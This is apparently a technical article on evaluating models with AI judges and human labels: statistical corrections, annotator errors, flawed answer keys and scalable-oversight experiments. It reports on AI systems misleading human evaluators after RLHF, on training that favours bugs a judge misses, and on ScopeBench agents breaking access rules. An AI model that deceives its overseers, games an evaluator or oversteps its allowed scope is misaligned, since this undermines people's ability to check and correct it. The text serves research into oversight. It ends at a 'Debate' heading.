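In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples. They also show that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise for pass-or-fail labels as any method can be without further assumptions. Their variance formula implies that, with many AI labels, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The team's correlation is 0.62, so the judge saves about 38% of the human labels, and the team's 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 325 would without a judge.

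AI judges of chatbot answers save fewer human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human preferences in a test modelled on LMArena. If each answer wins about half the time, the correlation between the judge's preferences and the human ones is 2 × 0.683 − 1 = 0.37, and the judge saves about 13% of the human labels. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.6 Sol would save about 22% and GPT-4.1 mini about 1%.

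*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether using a judge with Rogan and Gladen's correction takes fewer human labels than having people check a random sample. Eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. Using a judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that passed every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. PPI++ would have done better in such cases, because it can give a poor judge almost no weight. With few human labels, though, errors in estimating that weight, λ, can cancel out a small gain.

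Rogan and Gladen's correction is more useful than PPI when the team wants to reuse its human labels for a new model. Suppose the new model is right 80% of the time, and s and α stay the same. The judge passes 78% of the model's answers, which the correction adjusts to 80%. PPI would again subtract six points, giving 72%.

But s and α may not stay the same. If the new model is right only 60% of the time, like the old one, but its bugs are harder to spot, α might rise to 45%. The judge would then pass 72% of its answers, and the correction based on the old labels would give 70%, falsely showing a ten-point improvement. α is especially likely to rise if the developers trained the new model on the judge's verdicts, because that training favours bugs the judge overlooks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing human labels across models by default, and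 recommends publishing s and α along with the difference in s − α between the models, each with a confidence interval. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can reverse their ranking.

Public leaderboards pose a further problem for PPI because they may use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. Most versions of PPI assume that earlier labels don't influence what people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which adapts the method for rankings.

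### When the human sample contains errors

So far, the human labels have served as the truth. Choi and colleagues also work out what happens when they contain mistakes. If people pass a share s_H of the working answers and a share α_H of the broken ones, their own pass rate is

h = s_H θ + α_H(1 − θ)

Suppose the team's annotators are right 80% of the time, whether or not an answer works. If 60% of the answers work, they will pass 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. Measured against these annotators, the judge's s appears to be 81% instead of 90%, and its α 46% instead of 30%. With those values, the correction gives 56%, the same figure the annotators would have reached by labelling everything themselves. PPI also gives 56%. The error is larger for better models. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 74%.

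If the team knows s_H and α_H, it can correct the human pass rate in the same way, which gives (0.56 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 60%. The correction makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as large and requires some answers whose correctness is beyond doubt. Choi and colleagues point out that if nobody knows how reliable the annotators are, one label per answer isn't enough to determine the true pass rate. For code, the team can avoid the problem by running thorough tests on the 200 answers in its sample.

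The calculation also assumes that the judge and the annotators make their mistakes independently. If 10% of all answers contain a bug that neither notices, both will count those answers as working. The human pass rate will then be ten points too high, the judge will appear more accurate than it is, and none of these corrections will reveal the error.

On tau2-bench, the quality of the human labels varied with the question. Im's two annotators agreed on 84% of conversations about whether the agent had handled the request correctly. They agreed on 74% about whether it had followed the policy, with a kappa of only 0.31, even after meeting to settle on a common criterion. Measured against the final labels for policy compliance, no AI judge did better than labeling every conversation compliant. The judges may have been bad at this task, but the labels were too uncertain to test them well.

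### Where judges and people disagree

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 hacking tasks in a test environment and rules about what the agents were allowed to touch. The agents could complete the tasks only by breaking the rules. If an agent didn't complete its task, a judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 searched the record of its actions for a violation.

Five annotators had labelled 100 such records. They were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Compared with the majority's labels, most of the judge's apparent errors were on records that the annotators disagreed about. It missed no violations and wrongly flagged nine records, but one or two annotators had also seen a violation in eight of those nine.

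On tau2-bench, however, GPT-4.1 mini did no better when Im counted only the labels that both annotators had independently agreed on, and it still passed all ten of the remaining forbidden changes. Caldwell and colleagues used a stronger model, gave it a detailed list of what counted as a violation and let it search the full record, all of which probably helped.

The first 100 labelled records were available while ScopeBench's judge was being built, so an expert later labelled 100 new ones without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge again missed no violations. After weighting the new sample to match all the records under review, ScopeBench estimates that the judge wrongly flagged 9.5% of records without a violation, compared with 35% in the first sample.

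The correction depends heavily on which of the two samples is used to estimate the judge's false-positive rate, α. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task in 9.4% of its runs, which proves that it broke the rules in those runs, and the judge flagged 22.7% of the rest. With an α of 9.5%, the corrected share of runs in which the model kept to the rules rises from 70.0% to 77.4%. With an α of 35%, the judge would be expected to flag 35% of the remaining runs even if none broke the rules. It flagged fewer than that, so the estimated number of violations among them would be negative. The same would happen for five of the other seven models. A team therefore needs to draw its human-labelled sample from the same work that it wants to score.

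Human labels can also improve the judge itself. In Chae and colleagues' study of notes on homeless people, the language model at first found too few milestones. After further training on expert labels, its estimate for held-out notes matched the experts' estimate.

### Which items to send to people

The team can send answers to a person when the judge is unsure about them. Li and colleagues tested this idea with a stronger AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, in place of the person. They accepted JEV's verdict when its probability was above a threshold and used GPT-6 Astra's otherwise. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, 31% went to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. Sending 31% of 10,000 answers to people instead would cost the programming team between $15,500 and $57,000.

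The method depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. When both answers in a pair were written in a similar style, JEV was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a right one in 84% of comparisons. This fell to 76% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On longer prose with no reference answer, every language model that Li and colleagues tested had close to chance accuracy but was still confident. On two new sets of harder pairs, they had to pass on 74% to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy.

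Uncertainty about the right answer differs from disagreement among people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models what share of annotators would choose each label, and compared the predicted disagreement with the actual disagreement. For chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, the best correlation was 0.23, so the predictions explained about 5% of the variation. For hate speech, the best correlation was 0.46. Each item had only a handful of human labels, which made the measured disagreement noisy, so even a perfect prediction would have scored below 1.

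Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chatbots on items that divided people. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the reasoning models were usually based on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. Asking a model for a percentage also worked better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers, so a judge's consistency isn't a reliable sign that people would agree. Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better on hate speech and emotions, but their correlation on HelpSteer2 was close to zero.

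The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones may be better at this. For now, the evidence doesn't support using an AI judge to predict which chatbot answers people will disagree about. Collecting two human labels per pair for part of the data is more expensive but measures disagreement directly.

A team that sends only the doubtful answers to people can't use those labels alone to estimate the overall pass rate, because they leave out the confident mistakes. Choi and colleagues solve this by grouping answers by the model's stated confidence, drawing a random sample from every group and weighting the results by group size. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate. With 200 labels, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when each group's sample was proportional to its size, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number of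 labels. A simple random sample would typically have been off by about 2.8 points, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a bad allocation.

### Are AI judges more reliable than crowd workers?

There is a reasonable case for using AI judges instead of crowd workers. In the study of political and social research projects mentioned earlier, AI models agreed with the projects' own coders more often than crowd workers did. AI judges also give nearly the same verdict each time and cost far less. In the study of the word "they", researchers had to discard the work of more than half of the crowd workers.

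A judge that is more accurate than one crowd worker may be less accurate than several. If crowd workers are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. A judge that is right 85% of the time stays at about 85% however often the team runs it. But if the crowd workers mostly make the same mistakes, their majority may never reach 85%, in which case the judge is both more accurate and cheaper.

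Agreement with people is the only measure of a judge on matters of taste. If two functions both work and 70% of users prefer the shorter one, a judge that usually picks the longer one is wrong about what users want, however good its reasons. But when there is a true answer, as with whether code runs or crashes, or with the multiple-choice questions that Choi and colleagues used, researchers can compare both judges and people with that answer, and a judge can be right when most people are wrong.

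The hardest cases are those where a true answer exists but nobody has established it, as with many research proposals. When the judge and the annotators disagree in such a case, the disagreement doesn't show who made the mistake. Li and colleagues had people re-examine disputed items without telling them which judge had given which verdict. Of 69 such items from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one. A team can settle its own disputes the same way, provided it can find people who can recognise the right answer.

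## Recognising when a task is beyond its annotators

On some tasks, most annotators can't recognise the right answer, and they may not realise this, because a false belief feels like knowledge to the person who holds it. If enough of them share the same false belief, their labels can look better than those of a careful group that understands its task.

### When most annotators share a misconception

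Suppose five annotators compare 100 pairs of Python functions. In each pair, one function works and the other fails, and the working one is on the left half the time. Fifty pairs are straightforward, and everyone chooses correctly. In the other 50, the failing function has an empty list as the default value for one of its inputs. Python shares that list between calls, so entries from earlier calls turn up in later ones. Three annotators believe that Python creates a new list for each call, and they always choose the failing function because it is shorter. The other two are experts who know about the problem and always choose correctly.

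All ten possible combinations of two annotators agree on the straightforward pairs. On the deceptive ones, only four combinations agree, three among the misled annotators and one between the two experts. Average agreement is therefore 70%. If the team assumed independent errors, it would conclude that each annotator is right about 82% of the time and that the majority is right on about 95% of the pairs, when the majority is actually right on 50%.

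With nine misled annotators and one expert, agreement would rise to 90%, while average accuracy would fall from 70% to 55%.

Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates the true answers and the annotators' error rates together, makes things worse here. It has two main ways to explain the labels. Either the experts are always right and the other three are right half the time, or the three are always right and the experts are right half the time. For each pair of functions, we multiply the chance that the working function is on a given side (½) by the probability of each annotator's label:

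Experts always right: ½ × 1² × (½)³ = 1/16

Misled annotators always right: ½ × 1³ × (½)² = 1/8

Over 100 pairs, the likelihood is (1/16)¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ under the correct explanation and (1/8)¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻³⁰⁰ under the wrong one, which makes the wrong explanation 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. The method assumes independent errors, so the correct explanation requires three people who are right half the time to give matching labels 100 times in a row by coincidence, while the wrong explanation requires this of only two people. The method therefore gives the experts no weight and reports all 50 wrong answers as certain.

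A few known answers don't fix this, because the method can treat the errors they reveal as rare slips by excellent annotators. The correct explanation becomes the more likely one only when the team supplies true answers for seven of the deceptive pairs, which would take about 14 randomly chosen pairs. Even then, an algorithm that starts from the majority vote can get stuck on the wrong explanation. Using the known answers to measure each annotator's accuracy directly is safer, since the three misled annotators would get all seven deceptive pairs wrong.

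The team can get true answers by running the code, but only if the tests call each function at least twice. Buggy code will pass a test that calls the function only once, so whoever writes the tests needs to know about the bug too.

### Evidence from people who could not check the answers

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would get 25%. The question writers were trying to stump outsiders, so these figures don't describe ordinary science questions.

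The 34% doesn't show whether a vote among the outsiders would have helped. If each had a small advantage over guessing on every question, and their errors were independent, a large enough group would find most of the answers. But suppose everyone could answer the same 12% of the questions and guessed on the rest. Individual accuracy would again be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 34%, and a vote of any size would also be right 34% of the time. If the outsiders shared a misconception, the vote could do worse than chance.

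People may find it harder still to judge answers from a model trained to win their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by giving people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 18 percentage points on the programming problems and 24 on the questions about texts.

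This result is less certain than it first appeared. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, researchers who re-examined the code attributed much of the effect to bugs that made the training unrealistic. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The mechanism is still plausible, because any training that rewards approval also rewards errors that annotators overlook, but the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

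Sometimes the labels alone are enough to show that a task is beyond its annotators. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort short descriptions of published management studies into four tiers of quality. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that had published the study. Excluding ties, the experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.03 to 0.05 across the expert panel and a second panel of junior researchers, which is about what you would expect if each person were right 40% of the time and made independent errors. Anyone who calculated kappa would have seen that these labels were not a reliable answer key.

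The editors may be better judges than this suggests. The descriptions left out each study's methods and results, which editors normally see. A journal's prestige is also an imperfect measure of an article's quality, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a proxy.

They also trained small language models on thousands of earlier articles and their journal tiers, and the best one was right 59.2% of the time. These models agreed with each other far more than the experts did. Their kappa was 0.50 to 0.60, whereas independent errors at their level of accuracy would produce a kappa of only about 0.2. Much of their agreement must therefore come from getting the same descriptions right and making the same mistakes on others. Someone who saw only the agreement would greatly overestimate the models' accuracy.

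### Errors in the experts' own answers

Asking experts is the usual remedy when annotators lack knowledge, but experts also make mistakes. On GPQA, experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

When a model is nearly always right, even a few errors in the answer key distort its score. Suppose a model gets 49 of 50 physics calculations right, but the answer key has unnoticed errors on four of those 49. The model will score 45 out of 50, and its apparent error rate will be 10% instead of 2%. A weaker model that repeats the answer key's mistakes might score higher.

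Audits have found errors in several widely used answer keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or an unclear question. It found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only ones. According to FutureHouse, the benchmark's reviewers didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

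The way developers choose hard questions can also concentrate errors. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed. Suppose 2% of the proposed questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models answer 90% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. If the developers keep only the questions that the models "fail", the share with a wrong key is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 17%

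This share grows as models improve. If models answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, two thirds of the questions left would have a wrong key. A team that collects its judge's apparent mistakes into a new test set faces the same problem, so it should have someone recheck the labels on those items first.

### TASTE, a test of judging research proposals

Someone can find a wrong solution to a physics problem by repeating the calculation, but nobody can settle which research proposal is better until someone does the research, and often not even then. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. It used experienced researchers' preferences as the ground truth and looked for cases where the researchers agreed.

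Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals of about 200 to 250 words, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged them, four to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

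At first, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another for the same question, a researcher from the other discussion pair had the same preference 53% of the time. One reason may be that the proposals were similar in quality, since 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3.

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall:

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | After discussion |
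|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Only labels given with strong confidence after discussion were clearly better than chance, and they made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. For the rest, experienced researchers' judgements were almost useless for predicting what their colleagues would prefer.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause, so the shares are approximate.

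| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
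| Other | 19% |

Annotators who discuss a disagreement can correct a misreading or learn of an earlier paper, but they can't establish how well an untested technique will generalise. That question has a true answer that none of them knows. Disagreement over how much novelty should count is label variation, and no experiment would remove it.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Most of these pairs combine proposals for different questions. They limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which reduced the total from 166 to 92. They estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who gave the label, because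 different people had often scored the two proposals in a pair. They then checked whether the same proposal scored higher, leaving out ties.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others scored between about 41% and 59%, within the range that guessing could produce. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is too wide to rank most of them.

The gap between 77% and 60% depends on a small number of proposals and people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those four, the researchers' estimated accuracy is about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%. Baig and colleagues also tested their filters for confidence and score differences on the same data that went into the benchmark, so some of the agreement may be luck. But researchers differ in how they use a five-point scale, which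 probably lowers their estimated accuracy. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

The labels are still disputed after all these filters. For 63 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers' scores supported the label, and for 16 pairs most contradicted it. For the other 13, the comparisons were evenly split or produced only ties.

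It is also worth asking what 77% accuracy means here, because it is really agreement between researchers. If every pair has a true answer and the researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. For a model that is right with probability q and makes errors independent of theirs, the share of labels it matches is

0.87q + 0.13(1 − q) = 0.60

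which gives q of about 64%. Under these assumptions, the real gap is 23 points and not 17. If the researchers share a mistaken expectation about some technique, however, a model without that expectation loses points for being right.

The instructions told people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. This explains part of Fable 5's difficulty. It matched 69% of the labels when the proposals came from different questions and 31% when they came from the same question. Hiding the question raised the same-question figure to 47%, though that figure comes from only 18 pairs.

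The newest models in the test didn't close the gap. Every model released after Fable 5 scored lower than it did, and the latest, Claude Opus 5, matched 51% of the labels, about as many as a judge with no opinion about the proposals would.

Models do much better when experiments supply the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. The score depended on the outcome of the experiments, so no one had to agree on which design looked best. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power (estimated ratio 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). TASTE measures a different skill, choosing which project is worth doing, whereas TasteVal fixes the problem in advance. But a model that designs good experiments knows something about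 research, so it is harder to dismiss all its disagreements with researchers as errors.

### What a benchmark of agreed items can show

Keeping only the items on which people agree removes many random errors from an answer key, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. In the example with five annotators, a team that kept only unanimous labels would keep just the 50 straightforward pairs. Every label would be correct, but a model with the same misconception about Python lists would still score 100%, because the pairs that could expose it would be gone.

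If the team had hired only the three misled annotators, they would have been unanimous on all 100 pairs. A model that was always right would score 50%, and a model with the misconception would again score 100%. The filter can remove an error only if at least one annotator doesn't make it.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark built on the same principle. It contains 1,099 research proposals extracted from a pool of 35,209 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Ho, Liu and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were reasonably confident and gave similar scores for soundness, and dropped those with middling scores. Twelve language models judged whether each proposal's planned experiments could test its hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that the reviewers' scores marked as unsound.

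The reviewers had an advantage because they had read the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers labelled unsound. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

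A poor score on such a benchmark is more informative than a good one. If a model can't recognise flaws that reviewers agreed on, a team has little reason to trust it with harder cases, unless the reviewers were all mistaken. A good score shows only how the model does on clear cases, which may be a small and unusual share of the work. For TASTE, a score of 77% would justify letting a model stand in for one of these researchers on proposals they feel strongly about. It would give little evidence about the proposals on which they agreed no more often than chance, and none about whether the projects they prefer turn out well.

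A team that builds a benchmark this way should publish how many items it removed and why. It can also keep the contested items as a separate set and record which answers turn out to be right, if this becomes known.

### Warning signs and checks

Although the labels alone can't prove that annotators share a false belief, some patterns should make a team suspicious, and each suggests a check.

| Warning sign | Check | Limitation |
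|---|---|---|
| High agreement on items that should be hard | Have trusted experts judge a random sample | The experts may share the belief |
| Annotators approve almost everything | Plant errors in sound work | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Agreement rises again as items get harder | Measure accuracy at each level of difficulty | The hardest items may have no known answers |
| Annotators finish complicated items quickly | Give some people much more time | Labels can stay the same and still be wrong |

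The experts' sample has to include items on which the annotators were unanimous. If the experts check 60 of these and find no mistakes, the error rate among such items is probably below 5% (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the sample size). If the majority were right on 80% of split votes, the chance that the experts would side with the minority on all five they checked would be 0.03%. In the Python example they would do so every time, so a handful of checks would show that something was badly wrong.

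The team should choose these experts on evidence that doesn't depend on agreement with the annotators, such as having written similar code that works. Choosing the people who agree with the annotators most often would pick the three who were misled.

Planted errors test whether annotators notice problems that are known to exist. The team inserts a bug into some working functions and mixes them with intact ones. It has to count false alarms as well as caught bugs. When Ho and colleagues told models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong, GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099, catching every unsound proposal but also rejecting every sound one.

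The results also give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted bugs, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find 30 real bugs in the same work, the total is about 30/0.6 = 50, so they have missed about 20. This assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. Bugs that a model produces after training on human approval are probably harder to find, so 20 should be treated as a minimum. The planted bugs should also cover different kinds of mistakes, because a test with only syntax errors can't show whether reviewers understand default values.

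To measure accuracy by difficulty, the team needs items that have known answers and range from easy to hard. It might rank them by how long experts take to solve them or how often experts get them wrong. The table assumes two possible answers and independent errors on items of equal difficulty.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Agreement between two | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99.9% |
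| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 60% | 52% | 68% |
| 40% | 52% | 32% |
| 20% | 68% | 6% |

Annotators agree with each other as often at 20% accuracy as at 80%. If agreement falls as items get harder and then rises, the annotators may have gone from unsure to confidently wrong. Falling accuracy is also a reason not to rely on average accuracy. If annotators are right 95% of the time on functions of 20 lines and 60% of the time on functions of 200 lines, the team shouldn't expect the 95% to hold when the model starts writing whole programs.

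Giving annotators more time helps to identify errors that come from haste. The team could choose 50 answers that annotators judged in ten minutes and have the same people spend two hours on each, free to run the code and look things up. Suppose they change 12 labels, ten from "works" to "fails" and two the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the quick labels were probably too generous.

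Labels that don't change after two hours of work may still be wrong. In GPQA, people from outside a question's field had a search engine and plenty of time but answered most of the questions incorrectly.

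## Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

The outsiders who struggled with GPQA had no AI model to help them. A model that can write a program can also explain it, look for bugs in it or argue that it doesn't work. If such help lets non-experts judge correctly, the programming team can keep its annotators even as the code gets harder. But the model can also be wrong, and the annotators may not notice.

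### Sandwiching

Researchers can measure whether help improves people's judgements only if they know the right answers, but the help is meant for work that nobody can check. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching to address this. As *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, researchers choose a task that the model does better than laypeople but worse than experts. The laypeople judge with the model's help but can't consult the experts, and the researchers then check their judgements against the experts' answers.

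The programming team could run such a test with the three annotators who wrongly believe that Python creates a new list for each call. These annotators would judge functions with a model's help, and the two experts who know about the bug would supply the correct answers. A good result would be encouraging, but it would only cover errors that experts can recognise, and a model that outperforms every expert may make errors that none of them can.

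### Talking to the model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest kind of help, an open conversation with a model. People answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that they didn't have time to read in full. Those who could talk to the model did better than either people or the model alone. They reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

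In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for part of this result. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating the model's output. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20% of two-choice questions, and the model is right on 75% of all questions, including 75% of those the person knows. Alone, the person would score 60% by guessing on the other questions. By deferring to the model on those questions, they would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy gives 99.2%, so the person adds only 0.2 percentage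 points.

The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. The explanation also doesn't work for QuALITY, where people could hardly have known the answers beforehand. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and success, so Bowman and colleagues' result there still stands.

### Comparing people with a model they could simply trust

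Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, which the extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes in detail. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

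People scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation with the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer to every question. An experimenter who compared only the first two scores would wrongly conclude that the help had succeeded.

Let m be the model's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that people accept, and c the share of its wrong answers that people correct. People's accuracy with help is

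mk + (1 − m)c

This is higher than m only if

c / (1 − k) > m / (1 − m)

People have to overrule the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones, by a factor that rises with the model's accuracy. The factor is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time.

In the experiment, the model's direct answer was wrong for one question per person, or 192 in total. People got 72 of these right, so c was 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they got about 103 of the other 576 wrong, so k was about 18%. The ratio of c to k was therefore only 2.1. At these rates, people would have improved on a model that was right less than about 68% of the time, but this model was right 75% of the time, and they did worse than it did.

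Their 72 successes also overstate how well they evaluated the model. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after being wrong before. In 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Looking for contradictions is reasonable, but it won't expose a model that is consistently wrong.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, they did clearly better than the others. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. An overall score can hide a useful effect like this. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 12-point improvement on those would raise the overall score by only three points.

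### Why research can make people more confident in a wrong answer

In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

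The list didn't help. People who received it scored 73%, those who didn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored 75%. Ten other people, who did the research without AI help, scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers made no difference, but their scores don't suggest that the answers helped much.

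On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant felt sure of a wrong answer because nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

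Finding no evidence against an answer justifies a little more confidence in it. Suppose Ana is 75% sure that the model is right, and her searches find a contradiction 30% of the time when it is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. If she finds none, her confidence should rise to 80%. If she finds one, it should fall to 33%. Over many wrong answers, her average confidence should fall from 75% to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33% = 66%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They may have given too much weight to apparent support, too little to contradictions, or both. Alternatively, the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong may have been unusually misleading to research.

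The list may have failed because it wasn't very good. Experts judged that only 39% of the points GPT-4 had suggested for those 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of the experiment, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it. For a second wave, Recchia and colleagues changed some of the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer to most of the questions. The difference disappeared, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

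### Written critiques

A model can also point out possible errors, rather than suggest what to investigate. For example, one model writes a function, and a second lists suspected bugs with their line numbers. The annotator checks each one and decides whether the function works. This should be easier than searching the whole program. An annotator who doesn't know that Python reuses a default list between calls can still confirm the bug by calling the function twice, once a critique has pointed to it.

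In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques that covered more of the real problems also contained more imaginary ones. People can help by removing the imaginary problems, provided they don't remove too many real ones.

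Critiques also affect where people look. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which discusses AI reviews of research papers, notes that a detailed critique can cover a lot of evidence while steering human reviewers towards particular issues. If a critique lists five minor faults and misses the serious one, an annotator who works through the list may feel they have checked the program properly.

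*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI judge's assessment is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with scores at least two points off. Raters disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and with 10% of the judge's correct scores.

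On items without planted errors, the raters' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the judge's assessments. This probably overstates the benefit. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the judge's comments, and the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 when Dong and colleagues used the raters' own first ratings as the reference. Also, no group rated the videos a second time without AI, so a second look alone may have helped.

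### Debate

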